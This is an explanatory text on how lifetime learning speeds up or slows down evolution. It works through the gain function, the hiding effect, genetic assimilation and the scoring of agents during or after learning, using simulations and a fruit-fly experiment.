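g′/g = f<sub>l</sub>′/f<sub>l</sub> − f′/f

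The right-hand side is selection strength with learning minus selection strength without it. Since g is positive, this difference has the same sign as g′. Learning therefore strengthens selection where g rises with x, weakens it where g falls, and leaves it unchanged where g is flat.

Take f(x) = x and two kinds of learning, one that adds √x to an agent's fitness and one that adds x². At x = 0.25 the numbers are:

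| | No learning | Learning adds √x | Learning adds x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Slope of fitness | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Selection strength (slope ÷ fitness) | 4 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gain function | 1 | 1 + 1/√x = 3 | 1 + x = 1.25 |
| As x rises, the gain | stays the same | falls | rises |

A selection strength of 4 means that raising x by 0.001 raises fitness by 0.4%. With the √x bonus, which triples the agent's fitness, the same change in x raises fitness by about 0.27%, so selection is a third weaker. With the x² bonus, which adds only a quarter to the agent's fitness, it raises fitness by 0.48%, so selection is a fifth stronger. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the average benefit of learning whether selection will strengthen or weaken, because that depends on how the benefit differs between genotypes.

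Paenke and colleagues simulated both cases with populations of 100 agents that reproduced asexually. Averaged over 100 runs, the genotype improved more slowly when learning added √x than it did without learning, and faster when learning added x², though some of the differences were small.

### Why an equal bonus weakens selection

Learning weakens selection when it adds the same number of points to every agent's score. If two agents score 1 and 2 at birth and learning adds 2 points to each, they end with 3 and 4. The better agent would leave twice as many offspring as the other if scored at birth, but leaves only a third more if scored after learning. In the formula, a bonus of a gives g = 1 + a/f, which falls as f rises. By the same reasoning, subtracting the same number of points from every agent strengthens selection, provided all the scores stay positive.

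More generally, if learning adds l(x) points to fitness at birth, f(x), it strengthens selection only when l′/l is greater than f′/f, meaning that the bonus grows proportionally faster than f. A bonus that is larger for weak agents never strengthens selection, and one that is larger for strong agents may not either, as the √x example showed.

Fitness in nature has a true zero because it is a number of offspring, but an engineer's scoring scale often has no such zero. Adding ten points to every score, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, weakens proportional selection just as learning does when it raises every agent's score by the same amount. An experimenter who finds that learning weakened selection should therefore check where the scale's zero lies. Subtracting a constant from every score might restore the strength of selection.

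Learning may also change every agent's behaviour, rather than its score, by the same amount. *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) shows that the effect on selection then depends on the curve relating behaviour to fitness. Suppose fitness is the square of some skill, and learning raises the skill by one unit. Agents with skills of 1 and 2 go from fitnesses of 1 and 4 to fitnesses of 4 and 9. The better agent gains more, but the ratio between their fitnesses falls from 4 to 2.25, so selection weakens. If fitness instead doubles with every unit of skill, the same improvement doubles every agent's fitness and leaves the ratio unchanged. Learning strengthens selection only where fitness rises faster than exponentially with skill, so that the logarithm of fitness curves upward.

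### The hiding effect

Where the gain function falls, learning produces the hiding effect, which Mayley named in 1997. According to Paenke, Mayley's simulations suggested that the effect depends mainly on the fitness penalty for learning and the degree to which genes interact. When the penalty is high, an agent that needs less learning keeps an advantage.

Daniel Papaj's 1994 model of insect learning is an extreme example. Each insect is born with a tendency x, between 0 and 1, to respond correctly to a plant. Every trial moves its response closer to 1. Fitness is 1 − (1 − z)², where z is the insect's average response over its life. Paenke and colleagues proved that the gain function in this model falls as x rises, whatever the speed of learning.

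The effect is large at the plotted settings of 100 trials and a learning rate of 0.06. Without learning, an insect born at 0.25 has a fitness of 0.44 and one born at 0.75 has a fitness of 0.94, an advantage of 114%. With learning, their fitnesses are 0.984 and 0.998, so the same genetic difference gives an advantage of only about 1.4%.

Paenke and colleagues use "Baldwin effect" for cases in which learning increases selection pressure. The broader sense of the term also covers cases in which learning reduces selection pressure.

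### What the rule assumes

The derivation treats the genotype as a single number, x, although real genotypes have many dimensions. Paenke and colleagues suggest analysing each dimension separately and combining the results. The derivation also requires that fitness be positive and rise with x, both with and without learning, and that agents reproduce in proportion to their fitness.

The 2006 argument used the strength of selection as a proxy for the speed of evolution. In 2009 Paenke and colleagues proved the rule directly, for a population of any size, by calculating how far the average genotype moves in one generation. The proof starts with two agents. Suppose their genotypes are 0.25 and 0.5, so the average is 0.375 before selection. Without learning, the better agent leaves two thirds of the offspring and the average rises to 0.417. If learning adds √x to fitness, the better agent's share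 drops to 62% and the average reaches only 0.404. If learning adds x², its share is 71% and the average reaches 0.426. For any two agents, learning increases the better one's share exactly when it multiplies that agent's fitness by a larger factor than the other's. The rest of the proof adds agents one at a time and shows the result still holds. The proof requires that g either rise or fall throughout the population's range of genotypes, and that mutations be unbiased.

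This prediction is exact for one generation. After that, populations with and without learning have different genotypes, so comparing them at the same x becomes less accurate. Paenke and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulation where fitness followed an S-shaped curve and better agents learned more. The gain rose up to x = 0.14 and then fell. Both populations started near x = −3, and the learners pulled ahead, as predicted. The rule also predicted that their lead would peak when their average genotype reached 0.14, which happened in generation 184. The lead peaked in generation 159 instead, but it shrank only slightly over the next 25 generations, so the rule was fairly good as a rough forecast.

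The rule can't predict how long a population takes to cross a valley in the fitness landscape, such as the trap in the deceptive blocks, because crossing depends on rare events and the rule describes only the average. The rule also assumes that learning leaves the best direction unchanged. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017) studied a case where learning changes that direction. Their simulated foragers live through alternating seasons with different food. An inherited aptitude a, between 0 and 1, makes a forager better at gathering one food and worse at gathering the other. Foragers that could learn only which actions to take evolved their aptitude faster than non-learners, while those that could also learn the skill itself evolved their aptitude more slowly.

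When the seasons changed quickly, the learners evolved towards a different aptitude. Bennati and colleagues' fitness formula shows why. Suppose that both foods are equally common, that success equals skill squared, and that learning costs nothing. Without learning, a specialist with an aptitude of 0 or 1 has a fitness of 0.5, and a generalist with an aptitude of 0.5 has a fitness of 0.25. If learning can shift a skill by up to 0.5 in either direction, the specialist's fitness rises to 0.625 and the generalist's to 1. Learning therefore shifts selection here from favouring specialists to favouring generalists, so it makes little sense to ask whether learning speeds up progress towards a single best genotype.

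### When only rank counts

When selection depends only on rank, as in Nolfi and Floreano's rule, the gain function no longer determines whether learning strengthens or weakens selection. With f(x) = x and either the √x or the x² bonus, a higher x always gives a higher score, so a program that keeps the top fifth would keep the same agents with either kind of learning or with none.

Learning still affects selection if it changes the agents' order, as it did for P and Q, or if it creates ties. When every agent reaches the maximum score, ranking cannot distinguish between their genotypes, so selection stops under this system too.

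When the test is noisy, the size of the difference between two agents matters too, but the gap in points matters more than the ratio. An equal bonus leaves that gap unchanged, so the better agent comes out ahead just as often if the noise also stays the same. The √x bonus widens the gap, doubling the slope of fitness at x = 0.25, which makes a noisy ranking of similar agents more reliable. The same learning therefore weakens selection when offspring are proportional to fitness but can strengthen it when only a noisy rank counts. Results from experiments that use different selection rules aren't directly comparable.

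### How much training is too much?

In Papaj's model, learning hides genetic differences at every learning speed. In other cases, a little learning exposes them and a lot hides them. Keesing and Stork showed this in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), using a population of 200 networks that learned to recognise the first five letters of the alphabet.

Each letter was an image of 9 by 9 pixels. Fixed detectors picked out edges of four orientations at 49 positions, and trainable connections linked them to five output units, one per letter. The genotype had 490 bits, two for each combination of position and letter. Each pair of bits chose which of the four orientations started with a connection three times as strong as the others. During training, a network saw letters along with the right answers and adjusted its connections when it made mistakes. Its fitness was the number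 of the five letters that it classified correctly after training. Networks reproduced in proportion to fitness, with mutation and mixing of parents' genes. Offspring inherited the untrained genotype, so this is Baldwinian evolution with a true score after learning.

Keesing and Stork then found that, after 100 generations, networks whose ancestors had each received 20 training presentations performed clearly better at birth than networks from a population that had never trained. Within any one generation, fitness after learning was typically only 5% higher than fitness at birth. Keesing and Stork concluded that a network's performance depended more on its ancestors having learned than on its own learning. Learning can therefore have a large effect on evolution even when the average gain from it is small.

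They explain the benefit with two networks, A and B. At birth A recognises one letter and B recognises two, so a score at birth favours B. But A's connections are closer to a set that would recognise all five letters. After some training A recognises four letters while B still recognises two, so selection now favours A. The gain function doesn't strictly apply to this example, because the genotype closer to the solution has the lower score at birth. Training adds information to the score about how close a network is to the solution, as guessing did in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

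With too little training, the later score is nearly the same as the score at birth and lacks this information. With too much, A and B both reach five letters. Keesing and Stork found that after 500 presentations every network performed perfectly, so each had the same chance of reproducing whatever its genes, and the genes did not improve. In terms of the gain function, f<sub>l</sub> is 5 for every network, so its slope and the strength of selection are both zero. The best genes evolved with an intermediate amount of training because it was enough to separate A from B but too little for B to catch up.

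The best amount of training before scoring probably changes as the population improves. A test after 20 presentations separates the networks in earlier generations, but no longer does so once most of them can learn all five letters in that many presentations. To get around this, Keesing and Stork ran a second version of the experiment in which each network received a random number of presentations between 0 and 40, with the average still at 20. The networks' performance at birth improved significantly faster than when every network received 20. Keesing and Stork say that equal training performed twice as well as evolution alone, and varied training four times as well.

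Varying the amount of training helps because some networks are then tested close to birth, where better genes still raise fitness even after every network can pass the later tests. Suppose that A recognises three letters at birth, B recognises one, and both recognise three after 20 presentations. If every network receives 20 presentations, A and B have the same fitness. If a quarter of networks instead receive too little training to improve, A still scores 3 every time but B averages 2.5, so A's genotype leaves 20% more offspring.

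Keesing and Stork attribute this effect to the greater diversity of fitness in the population, but that can't be the whole explanation. Adding random points to every score would also make fitness more diverse, even though the added differences wouldn't reflect the networks' genes. Varied training has a similar drawback, since a poor network that gets 40 presentations can outscore a good one that gets none. With 200 networks, such luck should largely average out, but it could be a bigger problem in a small population.

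The task was small, with a single best region for the networks to move towards, and each point on the graph of training amounts is an average of only five runs. The comparison is also made by generation, and a generation with 20 presentations per network needs 4,000 presentations that evolution alone doesn't. But the saturation at 500 presentations doesn't depend on these details, because selection can't favour any agent when all of them reach the test's maximum score.

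### Fruit flies that could learn which fruit to avoid

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested the question in live fruit flies. They bred the flies for which of two jellies the females laid their eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. In every generation, 150 adults from each breeding line spent three periods of three hours in a dark cage with both jellies.

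In some lines the flies had a chance to learn. During the first period, the jelly that Mery and Kawecki were selecting against contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies. Neither jelly contained quinine in the second and third periods. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation from eggs laid on the favoured jelly, normally in the third period, so they scored the flies after learning. A female's contribution to the next generation was roughly proportional to the number of eggs she laid there, which is close to the gain function's assumption about selection. The other selected lines went through the same steps without quinine.

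Crossing the two fruits with the two kinds of treatment gave four groups. A fifth, the control group, was bred from orange eggs in one generation and pineapple eggs in the next. Each group began with eight separate lines, and the experiment ran for 47 generations. To measure innate preference, Mery and Kawecki tested flies from every line without quinine at generations 23 and 46. At the start, the flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. Paenke and colleagues give the averages at generation 23:

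| Favoured jelly | Eggs laid on it at the start | Generation 23, bred without learning | Generation 23, bred with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |

In flies from the same original population, the chance to learn slowed the evolution of an innate preference for orange jelly but sped it up for pineapple. Learning cut the rise in innate preference from 14 percentage points to 8 when orange was the favoured jelly, and increased it from 6 points to 13 when pineapple was.

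The evidence that the effect differed between the two fruits is fairly strong (p = 0.004 at generation 23 and 0.017 at generation 46). The evidence for each fruit separately is weaker, with p = 0.045 for orange and 0.024 for pineapple at generation 23. At generation 27, an accidental insecticide poisoning killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines. At generation 46, the difference was still significant for orange but not for pineapple (p = 0.20), which had only four lines left in each group. Even so, all four pineapple lines bred with learning laid a larger share of their eggs on pineapple (45% to 52%) than any of the four bred without it (41% to 43%).

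### Why did the two fruits give opposite results?

Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning helps most when a fly has a moderate innate preference for the favoured fruit. A fly that already strongly prefers it has little to gain, while one that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely visits the right one, and its preference may be hard to change. The gain function would then rise to a peak at moderate preferences and fall again. Selection for pineapple began at 42%, on the rising side, and selection for orange at 58%, on the falling side.

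Paenke and colleagues built this idea into a simulation of 150 flies, with a gain that peaked at 50%. After 23 generations, preference for orange had risen from 58% to 61% without learning and to 59% with it. Preference for pineapple had risen from 42% to 46% without learning and to 48% with it. The directions match the real experiment, though the changes are much smaller. But they chose the shape of the gain function to fit the idea and made it as steep as they could around the starting points. The simulation therefore shows that a peak in the middle could produce the result, not that real flies have one. They didn't measure how much learning helps flies with different innate preferences, which would be a more direct test.

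A peak at 50% also doesn't quite fit the pineapple result. The lines bred with learning went from 42% to 55%, so for part of that time they would have been past the peak, where learning slows evolution. Paenke and colleagues acknowledge that a higher peak would allow a stronger speed-up. The gain function also doesn't explain why selection without learning moved the preference for orange by 14 points and the preference for pineapple by only 6.

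Mery and Kawecki had considered other explanations. Female flies like to lay where others have laid, so a fly with an unusual innate preference for pineapple might follow the crowd to orange and leave few eggs on pineapple. If learning moved the whole population towards pineapple, that fly's genes would have more effect on where she laid. Quinine might also have harmed the flies that ate it, which would have added direct selection against genes for visiting orange. However, they never saw such harm, and it should also have sped up evolution in the orange lines, which evolved more slowly with quinine.

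Explanations that rely on learning have a further problem. The original flies showed no detectable ability to learn from quinine under these conditions. The lines bred with learning evolved that ability during the experiment, so the effect of learning on fitness changed as the innate preferences changed. The gain function assumes a fixed way of learning. When Mery and Kawecki tested the pineapple lines bred with learning, the flies responded in the third period to quinine in pineapple but not to quinine in orange, the lesson their ancestors had received in every generation. If the flies weren't using that lesson when they laid the eggs that counted, it's hard to see how it affected their evolution.

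Mery and Kawecki offer two possible answers. Perhaps only a few flies learned, too few to change the average noticeably, and these were the ones with the strongest innate preference for pineapple. Or perhaps the flies learned better in the early generations, when most of the evolutionary change took place. Neither answer has direct evidence. The experiment gives good reason to think that a chance to learn can push the evolution of innate behaviour in either direction, but the cause is uncertain.

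### Chess agents selected by rank

*Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) compared evolution with and without learning on a more complicated task. Each agent was a set of eight small evolved networks that adjusted the choices of a fixed program that predicts chess moves. In the learning condition, a reward signal also changed the agent's connections after every move, within narrow limits, and offspring did not inherit those changes. Populations of 20 agents played against Maia2, a program that imitates human players, set to the level of a weak club player. Resendez Prado ran each condition ten times for 50 generations.

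Fitness combined three measures, each averaged over 20 games: agreement with the prediction program's first choice (60%), win rate (20%), and whether the agent followed the program mainly when the program was confident (20%). The games included moves the agent made while still learning, so fitness reflected performance over the agent's lifetime.

The best agents improved faster at first without learning but levelled off by about generation 20, while those that learned improved more slowly and were still improving at the end. Their average fitness after 50 generations was 0.471 with learning and 0.485 without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.45). Over the last ten generations, fitness rose nearly eight times as fast with learning as without it (p = 0.04). Resendez Prado notes that the learning populations may simply be slower, and that longer runs would be needed to show whether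 they end up ahead.

The experiment can't establish that the hiding effect caused the slow start, although it looks that way. The top half of each population survived and the best agent always carried over unchanged, so selection depended on rank and the gain function doesn't directly apply. To affect selection, learning would have had to change the agents' order or how reliable the ranking was. The reported fitness of the learning populations also includes what the agents learned, so it doesn't show how quickly their innate play improved.

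Resendez Prado's main finding is that the ten runs with learning resembled one another more than the ten runs without learning did early on, but differed more from generation 34, as measured by agreement with the prediction program. Resendez Prado presents this as a reversal of a prediction by Paenke and colleagues that learning reduces variation. But in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007) studied when learning speeds up or slows down genetic change, not how far separate runs drift apart. A population can evolve quickly or slowly whether or not separate runs end up alike.

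In a smaller test that bears more directly on selection, Resendez Prado took two agents that had evolved with learning and had each play 100 games against the same opponent with learning off, then 100 with it on. One agent's win rate rose from 25% to 41% with learning, while the other's fell from 34% to 25%. Learning reversed their order, so selecting by win rate would favor a different agent depending on whether learning was on. However, Resendez Prado picked these two because they were extreme cases, and win rate made up only a fifth of fitness. Finding out whether learning generally helped the innately better agents more would require testing a whole population the same way.

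## Should mistakes made while learning count?

Resendez Prado's chess agents earned fitness from every game, including moves they made while still learning. Keesing and Stork tested their letter-reading networks only after training. The better choice depends partly on where the finished agent will learn. If a robot practises in a simulator before it starts work, its early mistakes waste only computing time. A robot that has to learn on the job may break things, and a score that ignores those mistakes could favour the wrong robot.

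Counting early mistakes favours agents that make fewer of them, either by learning faster or by being born with more of the right behaviour. When a task stays the same for many generations, this can lead to genetic assimilation, in which instinct replaces learning.

### What learning costs

Turney lists ten trade-offs between learning and instinct, several of which involve disadvantages of learning. An animal that hasn't yet learned to defend itself is easier to kill. Learning is less reliable than instinct because it requires the right experience, which an unlucky individual may never have. It also uses energy or, in a computer, processing time.

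Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, separates two disadvantages of learning. One is lost time, because an agent that is still learning gains less than a competent one. The other is the harm done by mistakes, which ranges from a bird eating a bad-tasting berry to an animal falling off a precipice. Mayley calls scoring an agent over its lifetime "continual" assessment and scoring it after learning "posthumous" assessment, and argues that posthumous assessment leaves out all the disadvantages of learning.

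That is too strong, because some costs are still there at the final test:

| Cost of learning | Does it lower the score over the lifetime? | Does it lower the score after learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent performing badly | yes | no |
| Mistakes with no lasting effect | yes | no |
| Mistakes that cause lasting damage | yes | yes |
| Missing the right experience | yes | yes |
| Energy or computing | only if it affects performance or the experimenter charges for it | only if it affects performance or the experimenter charges for it |

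Suppose a learner reaches 100 points in nine lives out of ten, but in the tenth it never encounters the right examples and stays at 20. Its average score after learning is 92, so it loses to an agent born with a score of 95 that never learns. Scoring agents after learning can therefore favour instinct when learning is unreliable, but it doesn't reward avoiding temporary mistakes.

### How a learned behaviour becomes innate

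Mayley writes the fitness of an agent that learns a useful behaviour as

F(i) = f(J) − C(I, J)

Here i is the genotype, I is the agent's behaviour at birth, and J is the behaviour it learns. The term f(J) is the fitness of an agent that does J from birth, and C(I, J) is the cost of learning J from I. If every agent in the population can learn J, f(J) is the same for all of them, and only differences in cost can make one fitter than another.

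Suppose each agent lives for 100 days and earns one point for each day it does the right thing. For simplicity, it gets everything wrong until it has finished learning.

| Agent | Days needed to learn | Score over the lifetime | Score on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | never learns | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| D | 0 (born knowing) | 100 | 1 |

If the population starts with agents like A, evolution can proceed as follows:

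1. A mutation produces B. Both scores favour B over A, so B's descendants take over, and soon every agent learns the behaviour.
2. Another mutation produces C, which is born closer to the right behaviour and so has less to learn. On the score over the lifetime, C leaves a third more offspring than B. On the last day they score the same.
3. C's descendants take over only if the lifetime score counts (or by luck). The same advantage then favours D, which leaves a quarter more offspring than C.

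Selection keeps favouring agents with less to learn, but the pressure weakens as learning gets shorter. Replacing the last two days of learning with instinct raises the score by only 2%. The pressure weakened in the same way for the last few question marks in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

The process also depends on the task staying the same. If the right behaviour changed in every generation, being born with the last generation's answer would not help. The lifetime score would still reward agents for spending less time learning, but evolution could reduce that time only by making them learn faster. Turney likewise argues that instinct carries no penalty in a static environment, but that learning has the advantage in a rapidly changing one because evolution can't keep up.

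### Mayley's test with and without a cost

Mayley tested the argument with 20-bit genotypes, where the goal was to have all 1s. An agent could learn by trying each possible single-bit change and keeping the best, so learning improved its score by at most one point. Each run began with 100 similar agents near a random genotype, as if the environment had just changed, and lasted 100 generations. Mayley compared a version with no penalty for learning to one in which any agent that used learning lost half a point.

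By the end, about 90% of the agents were innately correct when learning lowered an agent's score, compared with about 15% when it didn't. Most of the other 10% in the first case were new mutants, since the program changed one bit in about a tenth of all copies.

When learning didn't lower an agent's score, a genotype with a single 0 scored the same as a perfect one. There are 20 genotypes with a single 0 and only one perfect genotype, so if all 21 were equally common, about 5% of agents would be born correct. Mayley's calculation gives 18%, close to the observed figure, because perfect genotypes survive mutation better. A single mutation to a perfect genotype leaves one 0, which learning can fix, but a mutation to a genotype that already has one 0 usually adds a second, which is more than learning can fix. Being born correct therefore still has a small advantage, but it is too weak to make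 the behaviour innate in most of the population.

The half-point penalty was only a stand-in for a true lifetime score. Selection also depended on rank, and any penalty above zero would have put the agents in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can drive assimilation, but it can't show how large the penalty has to be when an agent's number of offspring is proportional to its fitness.

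In another of Mayley's results, the learners reached the top score in fewer generations than agents that couldn't learn, probably because they needed only nineteen innate 1s instead of twenty. Mayley attributes the difference to learning guiding evolution, but learning added about a point to nearly every agent's score, so it didn't change their ranking until the population neared the goal.

Penalizing learning isn't enough to make a learned behaviour innate if no small mutation brings an agent's innate behaviour closer to it. In a second version of Mayley's task, an agent's behaviour was a copy of its genotype if the genotype had an even number of 1s, and the exact opposite if it had an odd number. With four bits, the genotype 1000 produces the behaviour 0111. Learning needs to change only one bit to reach 1111, but evolution would have to change three bits of the genotype to make that behaviour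 innate. With 20 bits, it would have to change 19. Evolution never found the goal in this version, and penalizing learning made little difference. This version lacks the match between genotype and behaviour that Mayley calls neighbourhood correlation.

### The rise and fall of a learning rate

Mayley's agents all had the same fixed ability to learn. In *The rise and fall of learning*, Watson and Wiles (2002) let evolution change that ability too. Each agent was a small neural network that had to eat food and avoid toxin. Its genotype contained its starting weights and its learning rate, which set how far each lesson changed the weights. Food always looked the same, but the toxin's appearance kept changing. An agent ate whatever produced an output above a fixed threshold, and its fitness depended on how much food and toxin it ate over its whole life. Offspring inherited the starting weights,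 not the learned ones.

The average learning rate rose steeply for about 100 generations, until nearly every agent could learn to eat the food. It then fell to between about 0.025 and 0.15 and stayed there, while the agents kept eating well. At the same time, the networks' untrained response to food rose sharply. As in the example of agents A to D, learning spread first, and instinct then replaced most of it.

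At first, though, the agents' innate behaviour got worse. While learning rates were high, the untrained response to food fell below 0.5, the value Watson and Wiles expected from random weights. They suggest that small starting weights helped fast learners make finer adjustments, whereas large ones made them overshoot. An experimenter who tested only innate behaviour during those generations would have seen the agents getting worse, even though they were eating more food.

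Learning had two drawbacks here. An agent lost points while it was still getting things wrong, and a high learning rate could make it overcorrect. Watson and Wiles contrast their result with earlier simulations by French and Messinger, where learning had no drawbacks and genetic progress stalled once agents could learn the right behaviour. The contrast fits Mayley's account, but the simulations differed in other ways too, and Watson and Wiles didn't run a version of their own without the drawbacks. They also adjusted the threshold and the length of life until one or two of the best starting agents could just manage the task. The rise and fall is therefore a clear example of what can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens without such tuning.

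### How the learning curve changes selection

When mistakes made while learning reduce fitness, selection favours innate skill, and the strength of this effect depends on how performance improves during life. Paenke and colleagues extended their gain function, the factor by which learning multiplies fitness, to account for this improvement. They start with the case where all genotypes have learning curves of the same shape. Some agents may then improve more than others, but at any given age all have made the same share of their total improvement.

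Let f be fitness at birth, f<sub>l</sub> fitness after learning, and A the average share of the improvement that an agent has made over its whole life. If performance rises in a straight line from birth to death, A is 1/2. It is closer to 1 if most of the improvement comes early, and closer to 0 if most of it comes late. Fitness over the lifetime is then

F<sub>l</sub> = f + A(f<sub>l</sub> − f)

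Dividing by f gives the gain function for the lifetime score, G = 1 + A(g − 1), where g is the gain function for the score after learning. The slope of G is G′ = A × g′. Since A is positive, G rises and falls wherever g does. Lifetime scoring therefore weakens learning's effect on selection without changing its direction. If the curve is a straight line, lifetime scoring halves the slope of the gain function.

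The table uses the two examples from the previous section, where fitness at birth is x and learning adds either √x or x². It gives the strength of selection at x = 0.25. Without learning, that strength is 4.

| What counts | A | Learning adds √x | Learning adds x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after learning | 1 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Lifetime, fast early learning | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Lifetime, straight line | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
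| Lifetime, slow early learning | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| No learning | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the straight line, the change in selection strength doesn't shrink by exactly half, because selection strength also depends on the level of fitness. In the √x column, learning weakens selection by 1.33 on the score after learning and by 1.0 on the lifetime score, so three quarters of the effect remains. In the x² column, a little over half remains. Paenke and colleagues simulated these three learning curves and found the same order. Learning changed the speed of evolution most when only the end result counted, and least when agents learned late in life.

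The formula also connects the hiding effect with Mayley's argument. Suppose one agent scores 4 at birth, another scores 6, and both reach 10 by the end. Scoring after learning gives them equal scores, so learning hides the difference completely. If both improve in a straight line, their lifetime averages are 7 and 8, and the agent born better leaves about 14% more offspring. If both learn quickly, with A = 0.8, the averages are 8.8 and 9.2, and the advantage falls to under 5%. Lifetime scoring therefore preserves some selection pressure towards innate skill, but fast learning weakens it.

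### When some agents learn faster than others

Agents often differ in how quickly they learn as well as in how much. Paenke and colleagues simulated a case where learning tripled every agent's fitness by the end of its life. If agents are scored after learning, this doesn't affect selection, because they all gain by the same factor. But when the innately stronger agents improved early and the weaker ones late, learning multiplied fitness over the whole lifetime by 1.4 for the weakest possible genotype and by 2.6 for the strongest, so it sped up evolution. When the weaker agents improved early instead, learning slowed evolution down.

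Differences in timing can even reverse the effect that learning has on the final score. Take the earlier example of two agents that score 1 and 2 at birth and each gain two points by learning:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At birth | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| After learning | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Lifetime, if the strong agent learns early (A = 0.8) and the weak one late (A = 0.2) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

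Learning weakens selection here if agents are scored only after they have learned, but strengthens it if they are scored over their whole lives. An experimenter who records scores only at birth and after learning therefore can't work out how lifetime scoring would have affected selection. They would also need to measure agents with different genotypes during learning.

### The most direct comparison

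Hoke (2017), in *Nurturing as Safe Exploration Promotes the Evolution of Generalized Supervised Learning*, changed only how agents were scored, then measured both innate skill and learning. The agents were single artificial neurons that learned simple yes-or-no classifications, in an extension of a 1990 experiment by David Chalmers. In one version, evolution shaped only the learning rule, and each neuron began with random weights. In the other, evolution also shaped a separate set of starting weights for each task.

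Every agent trained for ten rounds on each task. Its fitness was either its score on a final test or the average of that score and its scores on ten earlier tests, the first taken before any training. Hoke calls the final-test condition "nurturing" because it protects agents from the consequences of their early mistakes, as a parent might. Each population had 40 agents and evolved for 1,000 generations. Hoke ran each condition 30 times for every number of tasks from 1 to 20, then tested the best agent from each run in several ways.

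The table shows which way of scoring produced the better agents.

| Test | Only the rule evolved | Rule and starting weights evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Innate skill, with learning switched off | no evolved weights to test | lifetime |
| Familiar tasks from random weights, final test | not reported | after learning |
| Familiar tasks from random weights, average during learning | not reported | after learning |
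| New tasks from random weights, final test | no clear difference (p = 0.399) | after learning |
| New tasks from random weights, average during learning | lifetime | after learning |

All the differences shown were statistically significant (p < 0.001). When instincts and learning rules both evolved, lifetime scoring produced better instincts but worse learning rules, as the cost argument predicts. On familiar tasks, when agents used their own evolved weights, each group did better on the kind of score used to select it.

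The last row is more surprising. When only the rule could evolve, counting early mistakes produced rules that learned new tasks faster and reached about the same final performance. When starting weights could evolve too, it produced rules that did worse on new tasks, even by the average score used to select them. Lifetime scoring rewards any way of avoiding early mistakes, and the likely explanation is that good starting weights were easier to evolve than a faster rule. An agent born with nearly correct weights needs only a rule that doesn't make them worse, so selection for rules that can learn from scratch becomes weaker.

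Instinct got harder to evolve as the number of tasks grew. The correlation between innate skill and the number of tasks was −0.83 with lifetime scoring and −0.63 with scoring after learning. Each extra task needed about 16 more bits of genotype for its starting weights, while the learning rule always took 35 bits. With 20 tasks that makes roughly 310 bits of weights, and at Hoke's mutation rate about three of them changed in every offspring. Hoke also reports that learning deltas were larger with scoring after learning and grew with the number of tasks. (The thesis prints the correlations for this growth as negative, presumably by mistake, since the text describes an increase.)

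This is good evidence that the choice of score can shift evolution between instinct and learning. But Hoke gives the sizes of the differences only in graphs, and the tasks were simple enough for a single neuron to solve. Using separate starting weights for each task also made instinct unusually effective, because each agent in effect knew from birth which task it faced. With one set of starting weights for all the tasks, evolution could not have stored an answer to each, and lifetime scoring might have favoured faster learning instead. The length of life also matters, as it did for P and Q, because early mistakes would have counted for much less if there had been a hundred more tests after training.

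### Protecting the young

Young animals are often protected before they have to compete, so their earliest mistakes count for little compared with later ones. Bullinaria simulated this in *Lifetime Learning as a Factor in Life History Evolution* with 200 neural networks of different ages. Each network had to learn the position of a circular boundary from a stream of examples, and its fitness each year was the share of new examples it classified correctly before training on them. Unprotected networks competed in pairs every year, and the loser could die. The fittest networks had offspring.

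Each network got its own randomly placed boundary, so the genotype couldn't encode its position. Instead, the genotype set twelve parameters, such as the learning rates and the range of the random starting weights. Bullinaria compared protection periods of 1, 10 and 20 years, during which the young could neither die in competition nor reproduce.

When networks were protected from competition for longer, they evolved to learn more slowly and made fewer errors on average as adults. The improvement came from the worst performers, since median performance was almost perfect by age 12 whatever the protection period. Early competition had favoured fast learning that usually worked but occasionally left a network with a high error rate for life.

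This differs from Hoke's rule-only result, where lifetime scoring produced faster learners with no detectable loss at the end. Whether speed harms the final result probably depends on the learning problem. Bullinaria explored this in a simpler model where the chance of getting permanently stuck rose in proportion to learning speed. Evolution pushed learning to be as fast as possible when this risk was absent, but slower learning and longer protection evolved together when it was present.

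When the protection period could evolve, it settled at about 15 years in a population that began to die of old age at 30. Longer protection improved adult performance but left less time to reproduce. Bullinaria then let protected networks reproduce. Protection grew to cover their whole lives, yet risky learning returned because the young were again competing to have offspring. Protecting young learners from death therefore does not remove the pressure to learn quickly if their early performance still affects how many offspring they have.

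### Learning in an open competition

In Ge and Cheng's grid of competing cells, a cell dies if it runs out of energy or gets too hungry, and it can reproduce at any point in its life if it has enough energy. It has no protected learning period and no separate test, so what it does while learning affects how many offspring it leaves, much as it would affect a lifetime score.

Ge and Cheng compared one type of cell that only evolved with two that also learned from reward. With the smaller of two network designs, the learning types lived an average of 67 and 63 steps, compared with 29 for the type that didn't learn. Their training fitness, which rewards survival and reproduction, was also about twice as high, at roughly 335,000 and 299,000 compared with 150,000. Learning evidently didn't put these cells at a disadvantage, even though their early behaviour counted towards their fitness.

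The results changed when Ge and Cheng took the best network from each run, switched off learning and evolution, and let copies of the networks compete. The small network that had never learned won most often, in 11 of 15 comparisons, but the larger network that had never learned won only 2 of 15, so neither approach had a general advantage. Each combination of cell type and network size also had only three training runs, and most of the match-ups had different winners in different runs.

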